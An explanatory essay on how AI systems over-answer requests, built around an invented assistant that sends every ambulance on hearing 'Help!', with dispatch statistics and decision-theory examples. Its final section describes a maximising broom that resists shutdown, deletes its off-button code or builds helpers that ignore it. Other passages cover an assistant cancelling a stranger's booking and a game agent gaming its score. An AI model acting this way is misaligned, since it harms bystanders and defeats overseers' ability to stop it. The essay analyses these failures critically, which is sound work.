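# Taking a request literally or inferring what the speaker wants: the case of the over-answered plea for help

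## The plea for help and the two ways of hearing it

People rarely say everything they want when they make a request. The listener infers how much to do, how soon, who should bear the burden and when to stop, usually without noticing. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have had to examine this process because a machine that follows the words of a request may lack the knowledge it needs to do so safely. The problem is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want.

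An invented example with no known author illustrates most of the difficulty. A person at home shouts "Help!" An AI assistant with access to emergency dispatch systems hears the shout and sends every ambulance, fire engine and police car it can reach. The person needed much less. They may have fallen and broken a hip, and needed one ambulance, or they may have been on a ladder that had begun to slide, and wanted whoever was in the kitchen to hold it.

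A literal reading of a request includes whatever its words cover, without the limits that the speaker left unsaid. The alternative is to infer the speaker's intent, which is what they wanted the request to achieve, including the limits they took for granted. Sending the whole fleet is an over-response, which means doing more than the speaker wanted in a way that burdens or harms them or others. Under-response is doing less than the speaker needed, as when an assistant mistakes the cry of someone with a broken hip for a minor complaint and reads out advice on bruises. A system in doubt can also ask a clarifying question before it acts, such as "Do you need an ambulance?" This takes two seconds, but a person who has lost consciousness will not answer.

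### Objectives and expected value

The usual explanation of why a machine might send everything comes from decision theory. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which includes even a thermostat. People who build AI products now mostly use the word for an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running programs, instead of only answering. Much of the difference comes from the harness, which Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, describe as the ordinary code around an AI model that controls which tools it can use. Without a harness connecting it to the dispatch systems, the assistant could at worst give a bad answer.

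An objective is what an agent's choices aim at, and designers usually write it as a number, or value, for each possible outcome. Optimising means choosing the action that scores best. Since the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it compares actions by expected value, the average of the values of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

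Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. A bet that pays £10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £3.

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, the designers supply V and the machine pursues it. V is then a fixed objective, which the machine treats as complete and certain, so nothing the speaker later says or does changes it. If V leaves out something people care about, the sum leaves it out too, and a more capable machine pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Suppose the person on the ladder hears the sirens and shouts "No, stop, I just needed a hand!" A machine with a fixed objective would treat the shout as another event in the house, with no bearing on V. Russell proposes that machines should instead remain uncertain about what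 people want and treat requests and commands as evidence about it. He formalizes this as the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows.

### How literal is "Help!"?

Taking the plea literally does not explain the assistant's response, because "Help!" names no action and no amount. Even a glass of water would count as help. Before the assistant could send anything, either it or its developers must have turned the plea into an objective, and quite different objectives would lead it to send every available vehicle. One is "Bring as many responders as possible to this address". Another is "make it as likely as possible that this person is safe in ten minutes", provided that every extra vehicle slightly improves the odds. The second has this result even though it is a fair paraphrase of what the speaker wanted.

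Philosophers of language have found the same looseness in requests that look far more definite. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, discusses John Searle's example of a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer speaks literally but assumes that the waiter will not deliver the meal to their house or encase the steak in concrete. Searle argues that such assumptions are indefinitely many, and that changing them changes what counts as carrying out the order. He also argues that nobody can write them all into the sentence, because the added words rest on further assumptions. *A contextualist challenge* describes this as the view that a sentence often has a literal meaning only relative to a background that the sentence does not contain.

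Not everyone has accepted this. Recanati contrasts it with Jerrold Katz's principle that whatever a speaker means by a sentence in context could be the grammatical meaning of some other, longer sentence. Searle had earlier defended a similar principle, which Recanati thinks is incompatible with Searle's later findings. If Katz is right, a speaker with enough patience could put everything they meant into words. But Katz also observed that speakers rely on context to avoid such long sentences, and a person on a sliding ladder has more reason than most to be brief, so the dispute matters little for the plea.

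The word "literal" can still be useful if it describes which assumptions a listener has dropped. Schneier and Raghavan repeat a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, hears "yes", cannot find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer fits the words, but the person giving it has dropped the assumption that the questioner is thirsty. The assistant that sends the fleet still assumes that the shout is sincere, that the trouble is at the speaker's address, and that help should come from people trained to give it, but it drops the assumption that some amount of help would be enough.

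### Three separate faults

The fleet could be outside the house because whoever answered the plea misread the words, set no limit on effort, or gave no weight to the costs to other people. The example does not distinguish these causes, but real cases show that they can occur separately.

Voice assistants have called the emergency services after misreading what people said. Fortune (2015) reported that telling Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, to "charge my phone 100%" made the phone place such a call. The likely cause was keyword matching, since "Phone 100" and "Phone 110" had the same effect, and those are emergency numbers in India and China. In Sydney, a boxing trainer's mitts apparently pressed the button that wakes Siri on his watch while he was shouting the punch combination "1-1-2" to a client. Australia's emergency numbers include 112. Police officers came to the gym, and health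 officials left a message that they had sent ambulances, according to Fortune (2023). To the trainer this must have looked a lot like the plea example, but no machine was maximising anything, and the watch placed only one call, for a reason unrelated to how much help anyone needed.

Schneier and Raghavan give an example of effort out of proportion to the request. The AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. The model opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local web server to take measurements. Willison had expected none of this. The model also found the bug, so it had clearly understood the task. Its effort was lavish but not endless, and nothing in the account suggests that the extra work harmed anybody.

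An assistant that disregards other people can harm them with very little effort. CSIRO's *AI Alignment*, an article from Australia's national science agency, describes a user who asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes and then to move the user up a waitlist. The assistant cancelled somebody else's reservation. It had read the request correctly and needed only one cancellation, but all the harm fell on a stranger whom the user had not mentioned and presumably had not thought about.

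In the plea example, the strangers are the next people to call for an ambulance. Operations researchers who study dispatch already include them in the objective. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model for selecting which ambulance to send, based partly on how each dispatch is expected to change the fleet's preparedness and therefore its performance in later emergencies. Sending an ambulance therefore counts as a loss even if it would otherwise have stood idle. The assistant's objective has no such term, so sending the last ambulance in the city counts as no worse under that objective than sending the first.

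Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, the AI reads a request literally and does the wrong thing, such as buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. In the second, it does the right thing but does damage along the way, such as booking a flight by breaking into the airline's database. They add that a single botched task can involve both. Their second category is too coarse for the plea because it combines doing too much with harming bystanders, and the scroll bar and gym class examples show that the two can occur separately.

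The two faults need different repairs. Misreadings call for better pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker means from their words, the situation and what else they could have said. Excess calls for mild optimisation, which covers any design that pursues a goal to a limited degree instead of as far as possible. Neither repair necessarily protects the stranger. A terrified parent may sincerely want every ambulance in the city. An assistant that sends them all has understood the parent perfectly and has not over-responded, since it did no more than the parent wanted, but a patient across town still has to wait for an ambulance.

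### What should the assistant be aligned with?

The parent's case shows that following intent is only one aim a designer might choose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI should not follow instructions extremely literally. The standard warning is the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel's modern example is an agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It circled the course collecting points and never finished the race.

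A bare "Help!" gives a system aligned with *instructions* little to follow. Whatever target the system substitutes, such as the number of vehicles at the door, is a proxy for the speaker's safety. Gabriel warns that optimizing even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous by the standard of the true goal.

An agent that follows *expressed intentions* does what the speaker means it to do, so it sends one ambulance or fetches the person in the kitchen. Gabriel thinks this may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices behind the words. To understand the plea, the agent would need to know what a fire engine is for. He also points out that intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful, and the terrified parent's intention is arguably both misinformed and irrational.

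*Revealed preferences* are those that a person's behaviour shows. An assistant might look at what its user did in earlier emergencies, but most users will have had very few, and Gabriel remarks that preferences are hard to model for rarely observed situations such as emergencies. The record would also be ambiguous, since someone who once refused an ambulance may have feared the bill, disliked hospitals, or felt better. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, a general problem that Gabriel takes from the literature.

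The agent that follows *informed preferences* does what the speaker would want if they were rational and knew the facts. This is most likely to help someone who shouts for help with a tight chest and wants only a glass of water, unaware that they are having a heart attack. But the system must correct the preferences it observes, and if it may overrule "just some water", it may also overrule people who know exactly what they are refusing. An agent aligned with *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for the person, would go further and send the ambulance even to someone who, fully informed, had decided against hospital. Gabriel's main objection to this is that people are not entitled to something just because it is in their interest. Three ambulances might serve the speaker slightly better than one, but that would not entitle the speaker to three.

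The last option is *values*, where the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. The other callers' needs now count in their own right, and the assistant can follow the speaker's intent unless doing so would deprive someone in greater need. Gabriel favours principles that let the user direct the agent within limits of this kind, but concedes that people disagree about which principles to choose and who should choose them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later asked developers whether only the user should count or other people as well. An assistant that aims only at intent would usually leave ambulances for others, because most people who shout for help assume their neighbours should have one too, but it would do so only if the speaker cared about them.

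### "Call me an ambulance"

Taking a request literally can also leave a plea for help unanswered. In an old iPhone screenshot, a user tells Siri that they are bleeding badly and asks it to call them an ambulance. Siri replies that from now on it will call the user "An Ambulance", and asks whether that is OK.

English grammar allows both readings. "Call me a taxi" is a request for a car and "call me Ishmael" is an introduction, and neither is more literal than the other. The right reading is clear here because the user is bleeding and nobody wants to be named after a vehicle. Siri's only error was misreading the request, which led to an under-response, with no excessive action and no harm to third parties. Siri asked before acting, but the question was useless because it invited the user to confirm the wrong reading, and a clarifying question has to offer the right one.

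Siri improved. Fortune reported in 2016 that Stacey Gleeson, an Australian mother, saw that her one-year-old had turned blue, dropped her phone in panic, and shouted to Siri to call an ambulance, which it did. Some Android phones were slower to change. Naked Security's *Some Androids don't call 911* reported that saying "call an ambulance" could bring up a list of ambulance companies or a blog post on when it is appropriate to call one. A patient-transport firm in Boise, Idaho, which came first in the local search results, was getting misdirected emergency calls several times a week. Google replied that the supported command was "Hey Google, call 911" and that it did not encourage the other wording. This requires people to word their request precisely during an emergency, when it is hard to do so.

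A phone that connects such requests to the emergency number will sometimes connect the wrong ones, as the boxing trainer found. The error does less harm than it might, because the call reaches a person who can ask what has happened and decide what to send. An assistant that dispatches the vehicles itself must make that decision based only on the shout and whatever else it can observe.

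## The emergency call worked through with numbers

An assistant that controls the vehicles has to decide how many to send and whether to ask anything first. Two small calculations show what each decision depends on. Their numbers are all invented, so the totals mean little, but changing one number at a time shows which assumptions matter. Ambulance services make both decisions every day, and their records give some idea of which assumptions are realistic.

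### How many vehicles to send

Suppose the fixed objective is "maximise the chance that help arrives in time", and that each vehicle has a 90% chance of arriving in time, independently of the others. Help fails to arrive only if every vehicle is late, so with *n* vehicles the chance of success is

P(n) = 1 − 0.1ⁿ

One vehicle gives 0.9, two give 0.99 and three give 0.999. Each added vehicle gains much less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero, so the assistant sends every vehicle it has. It has understood the words, the address and the kind of emergency correctly.

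Now suppose each vehicle sent takes 0.02 off the score, because it leaves other people with less cover. One vehicle then scores 0.88, two score 0.95 and three score 0.939. Two is the best number, since the third adds only 0.009 to the chance of success but takes off 0.02. Forty vehicles score 0.20, far worse than one, and fifty score about as well as sending nobody.

Leaving out a cost is therefore enough to produce an over-response, but estimating it badly does much less damage. If the designer had set the cost per vehicle at 0.00001, two thousand times too low, the best number of vehicles would rise only from two to five. The effect is this small because each vehicle is so likely to arrive in time. If each had only a 10% chance, the best number would be 16 at the higher cost and 88 at the lower one.

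The calculation also makes two simplifications that, if anything, raise the number of vehicles to send. It treats the vehicles as independent, although one closed bridge can delay them all, and it values every ambulance equally, although the last one available in a city is worth more to other callers than the first.

For about forty years, England's ambulance services worked towards a target with a similar gap. By the end, they had to reach three-quarters of urgent calls within eight minutes, and the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter from the medical director Bruce Keogh to the health secretary, describes services sending several vehicles to one patient in a race to "stop the clock". NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) puts the number at three or even four. One in four ambulances turned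 back before reaching the scene. A quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment were first reached by a vehicle, often a motorbike, that could not take them there. Keogh argued that the target could lengthen waits and lead to deaths.

No service sent its whole fleet, presumably because the next urgent call would start another response-time clock. The objective therefore gave other callers some weight, though too little. Practice also varied widely under the same target. *NHS Ambulance Services* (National Audit Office, 2017) reports that the share of incidents in which a service deployed an ambulance and later stood it down ranged from 4% to 46% across trusts. The target encouraged over-response, but some trusts evidently avoided it. To address the problem, NHS England changed when the clock stops. Outside the most urgent category, if a patient needs transport, the clock now stops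 only when the vehicle that takes them arrives.

### Three readings of one shout

The first calculation assumed that the speaker was in danger, which a shout of "Help!" does not establish. Suppose instead that the assistant considers three readings and three responses, with these probabilities and payoffs:

| | Medical emergency | Fire | Trivial | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
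| Send one ambulance | 95 | 20 | −5 | 47.5 |
| Send the whole fleet | −101 | −101 | −200 | −140.6 |
| Ask first | 93 | 90 | 1 | 55.9 |

The payoffs combine the benefit to the speaker with the burden on everyone else. One ambulance does nearly all that a patient needs, helps somewhat at a fire, and makes a wasted trip if the speaker only wanted a jar opened. Sending the fleet has a poor payoff in every case because it leaves the city without cover. Asking first delays help for a patient slightly, but it lets the assistant send a fire engine if there is a fire and no vehicle if the speaker only needs help with a jar.

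For one ambulance, the expected value is

0.50 × 95 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.40 × (−5) = 47.5

Asking scores 8.4 points higher, mainly because it catches emergencies that need a different vehicle. The chance of fire, though the least likely reading, adds 7 points because an ambulance cannot put one out. The chance of a trivial request adds 2.4 because asking can save a wasted trip, and the delay in a medical emergency subtracts 1.

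If the assistant has also heard a fall and a groan, it might hold beliefs of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03 instead. Sending an ambulance at once now wins, by 90.50 to 90.18. A question is worth its delay only if some answer would change what the assistant does, and here such an answer has become unlikely. Writing *m*, *f* and *t* for the probabilities of medical emergency, fire and triviality, asking beats sending one ambulance whenever

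70f + 6t > 2m

If fire is ruled out, the assistant should ask only if the chance of a trivial request is above 25%. If a trivial request is ruled out, a 3% chance of fire is enough to justify asking. Under the original beliefs, asking remains the best choice until the delay harms a real patient by 18.8 points, instead of 2.

An assistant can have sensible doubts about what the shout means and still send every vehicle, if its payoffs again leave out the harm to the neighbours. Suppose the fleet's poor score includes a 200-point penalty for emptying the city. Without that penalty, the fleet's payoffs become 99, 99 and 0, and its expected value rises to 59.4, which is higher than that of asking. The fleet still comes out ahead, by 59.4 to 58.9, if the other two responses also lose a 5-point penalty for any vehicle they send.

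The table leaves out the case where the speaker cannot answer. The assistant would then need a rule for silence, which is ambiguous. The table also omits the option of sending an ambulance and asking questions while it is on its way. That gets help moving sooner but ties up a vehicle that may have to turn back. Dispatchers sometimes ask before sending an ambulance and sometimes after, depending on what they hear first.

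### What dispatchers ask before they send

Emergency services decide at least some of the questions a dispatcher asks. In *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues (2023) describe the Finnish system. The type of emergency determines a series of mandatory and optional questions, and software uses the answers to assign one of four priorities. For the top two, an ambulance comes with lights and siren. For the third, a crew must reach the patient within 30 minutes, and for the fourth, within two hours. Dispatchers in the Swiss canton of Vaud, who are nurses and paramedics, have more freedom. They choose most of their questions but must always ask whether the patient is conscious and how well they are breathing, according to Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015) in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch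 centre*.

England tested how long this questioning should last. Under the old rules, the response-time clock started after 60 seconds on all but the most urgent calls, even if the call-taker didn't yet know what was wrong. From October 2015, several services could take up to 180 seconds, while four others kept the old limit. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*, compared the two groups before and after the change.

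For the second most urgent category, services assigned a vehicle about a minute later than before, but the median time until one reached the patient did not change. The slowest arrivals in that category became almost three minutes faster. Services also assigned fewer vehicles to each incident, about 6 fewer per 100 incidents in that category and 12 fewer per 100 in a lower-priority one. Turner and colleagues estimated that across England this would free 10,243 vehicles a week to answer other calls, though they warned that this did not mean the same number of extra responses. However, the median wait for lower-priority patients rose by 149 seconds.

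Questioning callers for longer apparently didn't make urgent patients wait longer on average, because it left more vehicles free to reach them. The invented payoffs miss this effect, since they count the delay from asking as a loss to the patient but ignore the vehicles freed by questioning other callers. The comparison is good evidence, though the services agreed to their roles rather than being assigned them at random. The benefit also had a limit. When one service later tried 240 seconds, it kept its gains and perhaps added a little, but at 300 seconds some response times began to lengthen. Two other services finished assessing at least 90% of their calls within 240 seconds, so there was little left to learn in the last minute.

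This extra time did not apply to the callers who most urgently needed help. The trial services began with three questions about consciousness and breathing, and sent help at once if the patient was not breathing, or was unconscious and breathing noisily. In London, these questions cut the average time to spot a possible cardiac arrest from 65 seconds to 35. South Central Ambulance Service found that the opening questions and a few obvious descriptions, such as choking, caught fewer than half of its most urgent calls. It added four more descriptions that would trigger immediate dispatch, including fits and breathing problems, and caught about three-quarters. It accepted that some less urgent patients would get a vehicle sooner than they needed one.

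The response that follows the questions also depends on urgency. NHS England's 2017 standards set target average response times of 7 minutes for the most urgent 8% of calls and 18 minutes for the next 48%. For the rest, services should reach nine in ten patients within two or three hours, depending on the category. Even these targets strain the supply of vehicles. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) gives an average of 8 minutes 5 seconds for the most urgent calls in June 2026, and services have not met the 7-minute standard since April 2021.

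Wales kept the eight-minute target until July 2025. The Welsh Government (2025) reported that a review had found no evidence that the existing model improved outcomes. In the pilot that replaced it, ambulances still go as quickly as possible to people in cardiac arrest or at high risk of it. For other calls once in the same category, a clinician may listen live or review the call straight afterwards, then decide whether the patient needs an immediate visit (Welsh Ambulance Service, *Shifting the Response Paradigm*, 2026). The service also now measures how often patients' hearts restart and how soon a defibrillator arrives, which are much closer to what a caller wants than the arrival of the first vehicle.

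### How often they send too much or too little

Over-triage is an urgent dispatch to a patient who turns out not to need one, and under-triage is a non-urgent dispatch to a patient who needed an urgent one. Salminen and colleagues examined 6,416 dispatches around Tampere in August 2021 and compared the dispatcher's priority with what the crew found. Of the 2,341 urgent dispatches, 71% were over-triage, and of the 4,075 non-urgent dispatches, 3% were under-triage. Dami and colleagues found 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage in Vaud for 2011.

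The low under-triage rates are only partly reassuring, because they are shares of all non-urgent dispatches, most of which went to people with minor problems. The Finnish crews judged 814 patients to be urgent, and dispatchers had sent 126 of them, about 15%, a non-urgent response. The equivalent share in Vaud was 14%. Both systems underestimated roughly one serious case in seven, even though they sent urgent responses to a great many people who did not need them.

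A high over-triage rate also doesn't prove that dispatchers chose badly, because the crew judges the call after seeing the patient. A dispatcher who sends a crew with sirens whenever the chance of a real emergency is above one in ten may be right to do so every time, even if most trips turn out not to be emergencies. The Finnish figures roughly indicate where dispatchers set that threshold. A quarter of dispatches in the lower of the two siren categories were truly urgent, against about 4% in the category just below. If dispatchers were maximising expected value and ranking calls well, this would mean they treated a missed emergency as somewhere between 3 and 22 times as bad as a needless siren. The range is wide, but it fits a service that leans towards sending help while still counting needless sirens as a harm.

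When the caller is not with the patient, or nobody can reach the patient during the call, the Finnish dispatch software offers only urgent priorities. Crews found 88% of these dispatches non-urgent, and Salminen and colleagues suggest adding a non-urgent option. For suspected cardiac arrest, crews found only 8% non-urgent, though from just 51 dispatches, so over-triage depends heavily on what the dispatcher could find out.

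There is no agreed acceptable rate of over-triage or under-triage for dispatch. Dami and colleagues cite American College of Surgeons recommendations of 30–50% over-triage and 5–10% under-triage, but these are for trauma patients in the field. Dami and colleagues consider their own over-triage rate of 78% unacceptable. Comparisons with other places don't establish an acceptable rate, because researchers define urgency differently. *Overtriage and undertriage in a prehospital system over 7 years* (Carenzo, Barra and colleagues, 2013) reported a median overestimation of only 10.0% and underestimation of 1.5% in the Italian province of Novara. In the earlier studies that Dami and colleagues list, over-triage rates range from 29% to 73% and under-triage rates from 3.5% to 32%.

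Sending more help does not necessarily make patients safer either. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, cites a helicopter service with both 44% over-triage and 20% under-triage. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better information can reduce both. Adding a nurse to the call may not provide that information. In Sweden, *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* found that dispatchers working with a nurse sent fewer top-priority ambulances but agreed with the ambulance crew less often than dispatchers working alone. Because the study was observational, the nurses may have handled harder calls.

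The harm done by a needless dispatch is hard to measure. Dami and colleagues and Salminen and colleagues both mention shortages for other patients and the danger of driving with sirens, and the Finnish paper adds exhausted crews, but neither study measured these harms. One crew member in *Ethical challenges experienced by prehospital emergency personnel* described spending an hour and a half taking a patient with a broken finger to hospital, while a serious accident could have happened nearby. *Cross-sectional study of the prehospital management of adult patients* reports that 194 vehicles were sent to 132 suspected seizures. Only 8.3% of the patients needed emergency drugs to stop the seizure, and none was in cardiac arrest. The ambulance services had reason to hurry, because a cardiac arrest can look like a seizure and callers often cannot tell whether the patient is breathing. The charge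 of 0.02 per vehicle stands for a real harm, but these studies don't show how large it is.

### What a minute costs in cardiac arrest

In cardiac arrest, a delay of seconds can matter. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* states that every minute of delay reduces the chance of survival by 10%. Turner and colleagues cite research in which survival rises by 24% for each minute cut from the response time. The 10% can't mean percentage points for an average patient, because Turner and colleagues put survival in England at 7.9% of 28,729 cases a year. They use the 24% as a relative change, which would raise a survival rate of 7.9% to about 9.8%.

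On that basis they estimated that recognising arrests 30 seconds sooner everywhere, as London had done, could save 272 more lives a year. This is an extrapolation, and they say further research must show whether earlier recognition brings crews to patients sooner. For most other conditions, the evidence suggests that a faster response makes less difference to survival. They describe a British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies that found no difference in mortality when the response took longer than eight minutes. The invented table's two-point deduction for asking is probably too small for a cardiac arrest and too large for most other calls.

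But even in cardiac arrest, sending more vehicles is no substitute for asking questions. The York project puts the useful window for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at three to five minutes, and ambulances in England take about eight minutes on average to reach the most urgent patients. Someone already in the room therefore usually has to start CPR, following instructions over the phone, and the call-taker can give those instructions only after finding out that the patient is not breathing. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022) reports that call operators miss around 25% of these arrests, which is why the project is testing AI support for operators. If the speaker in the plea example has collapsed, forty ambulances would help no more than two during those first minutes, but a question to whoever is in the kitchen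 might help a great deal.

### Phones that place the call themselves

Millions of people now carry a device that can call the emergency services without being asked. Apple's Crash Detection, introduced in 2022 on the iPhone 14 and newer watches, looks for signs of a severe car crash and sounds an alert. The alert is in effect a clarifying question. If the owner does not respond, silence counts as a yes and the device places a call. MacRumors' *Apple responds to false Crash Detection report* (2023) gives the wait as 20 seconds, and Android Authority gives it as 10.

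When an automatic crash call from a ski slope is silent, the phone is often deep in the skier's pocket. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) quotes one explanation, that the phone registers the chairlift ride as a car journey and the sudden stop at the bottom of the run as a crash. Falls can also trigger a call. Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to the Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. In Cook County, Minnesota, the sheriff told Fox Business, in *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*, that his dispatch centre had received 155 false calls since 1 December.

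The dispatchers then ask again by calling the phone back. In Summit County the owners often do not answer, and if the dispatchers cannot reach anyone, ski patrol goes to the coordinates that the device sent. Responding in stages takes fairly little effort, but the calls still take up staff time. Pitkin County, also in Colorado, received 15 to 20 such calls a day, and its one or two operators sometimes had to put existing emergency calls on hold. The Colorado Sun reported that none of the automatic calls from the slopes there had so far been a real emergency. Summit County's interim director, Trina Dummer, told KUNC, in *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023), that her centre was "absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need it".

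Suzie Butterfield, a dispatch supervisor in a different Summit County, in Utah, told skiers to leave the feature on, because someone could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight. AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection still sending deluge of false alarms from skiers* put the Utah count at three to five alerts a day, which may explain some of the disagreement. Finding an unconscious skier is equally valuable in both states, but each false alarm does more harm where there are more of them and only one or two people to answer them. The feature also worked as intended near Vail, where two phones reported a real car crash, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*.

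Apple said its updates in late 2022 were meant to reduce false calls, and told Pitkin County that another fix would come in early 2023. Summit County's count was higher in January than in December despite the earlier updates, although more skiers or more new phones could have caused the increase. Resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their phones or switch the feature off.

Android phones had a simpler problem. An update let users call the emergency services by pressing the power button five or more times, and phones did this by accident in pockets and bags. In June 2023 British police chiefs blamed the function for part of a record volume of 999 calls, as Jacques (2023) reported in *Android smartphone update results in record volume of 999 calls*. Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls in 19 hours on one Sunday, according to AppleInsider's *Android has an emergency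 call false positive problem too*. A silent call could occupy an operator for up to 20 minutes, according to a BBC report cited by 9to5Google. At 20 minutes each, the 169 calls would have taken about 56 hours of staff time. The phone showed a countdown during which the owner could cancel the call, but that helps only someone who is looking at the phone. Google advised people to switch the function off until a fix arrived, as Cuthbertson (2023) reported in *Android update blamed for record number of 999 calls*, and expected phone makers to issue updates.

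Automatic calls can also lead to too little help. *Comparison of dispatching after motor vehicle accidents* compared 111 road accidents reported automatically by the car with 1,435 reported in other ways. Crews had to request more units in 23.4% of the automatically reported accidents and about 9% of the others. An automatic call can report a crash and its location, but it may not include the number of people hurt.

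## The enchanted broom and the overflowing cauldron

The assistant that sends every vehicle has an objective that leaves out the harm to other people. It also never counts the job as done. Researchers often illustrate this second fault with a story about a broom.

### Wiener's literal-minded magic

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a sorcerer goes out and leaves his young servant to fill the water butt. The boy remembers part of an incantation and uses it to make a broom fetch the water, which it does promptly and efficiently. When the butt begins to overflow, he realizes he has forgotten the words that stop the broom, and he is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home.

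Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the story to warn about automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he paired it with the example of a bottle factory run for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, argued that magic is dangerous because it grants requests literally, regardless of what people intend. His harshest example is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if its own side died out, unless its programmers had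 included survival in the definition of victory.

The requests in these stories have different faults. The father's wish didn't rule out harm, but it was limited to £200, and the talisman delivered no more than that. The broom and the bottle factory kept working after people wanted them to stop.

Wiener was especially concerned with whether people could intervene. People usually get what they want through feedback, checking each intermediate result against what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. A fast machine may finish before its owner has the information to object. If people cannot interfere once it has started, Wiener wrote, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle for taking over. By that standard, the apprentice's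 mistake was to start the broom without knowing how to stop it.

### Why a full cauldron is never full enough

In a 2017 talk at Google, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the story mathematically. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* is the transcript. Soares used Disney's version from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse is the apprentice and must fill a cauldron, and imagined Mickey writing a program for the broom. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The program searches the available actions and picks one with about the highest expected score it can find in the time it has.

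This looks like a goal that the broom can finish. A score of one point per bucket would obviously reward pouring forever, but here a full cauldron scores 1 and extra water cannot raise that. The difficulty is that the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. There may be a leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. If the broom gives fullness a probability *p*, its expected score is

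EV = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Maximising the score therefore means maximising *p*. Suppose *p* has reached 99.9% and one more pail would raise it to 99.91%. The pail adds 0.0001 to the expected score, and the score subtracts nothing for effort, water or the state of the floor. So the broom pours it, then faces the same choice about the next pail. When more water stops helping, the broom can still raise *p* by inspecting the cauldron again, fitting a second sensor, or keeping away anyone who might tip the cauldron over.

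A real computer can store only so many decimal places. If a program stores the chance of success in the emergency calculation as an ordinary 64-bit number, the value is the same for seventeen vehicles as for eighteen. But seventeen is already far too many, and a programmer could accidentally remove even this limit by storing the chance of failure instead.

Soares sees two problems with Mickey's program. It leaves out most of what Mickey cares about, and it pushes the expected score as high as it can. To illustrate the first problem, he lists some of the scores Mickey himself would give, including −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, +0.2 if the result is funny, and "a whole lot more".

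With the flood term included, even a maximising broom would stop fairly soon. At 99.9% it has at most 0.001 left to gain, so it would stop once the next pail carried more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood. For a death, the limit would be one in a billion. The flood requires both maximising and an incomplete score, because a broom that maximised Mickey's complete score would do nothing he objected to, and a lazy broom with an incomplete score would seldom do much damage. Since nobody can list everything Mickey cares about, some researchers have tried to restrain the maximising instead.

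Wiener's handle may not help with a broom like this. Switching the broom off lowers *p*, so a broom that can foresee being switched off scores higher by preventing it. Soares considers adding a button to the score, so that once Mickey presses it the broom scores 1 for being suspended. The broom then has a reason to make him press the button or to stop him, depending on whether being suspended or filling the cauldron is easier. Designers can remove that reason by making both outcomes worth the same to the broom in expectation. But the broom then plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it might delete the button's code as unused or build a helper that ignores the button. Soares knew of no design that met all his conditions.

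### Settling for good enough

An obvious repair is to stop asking for the best. An agent satisfices if it accepts any action whose expected score reaches some threshold.

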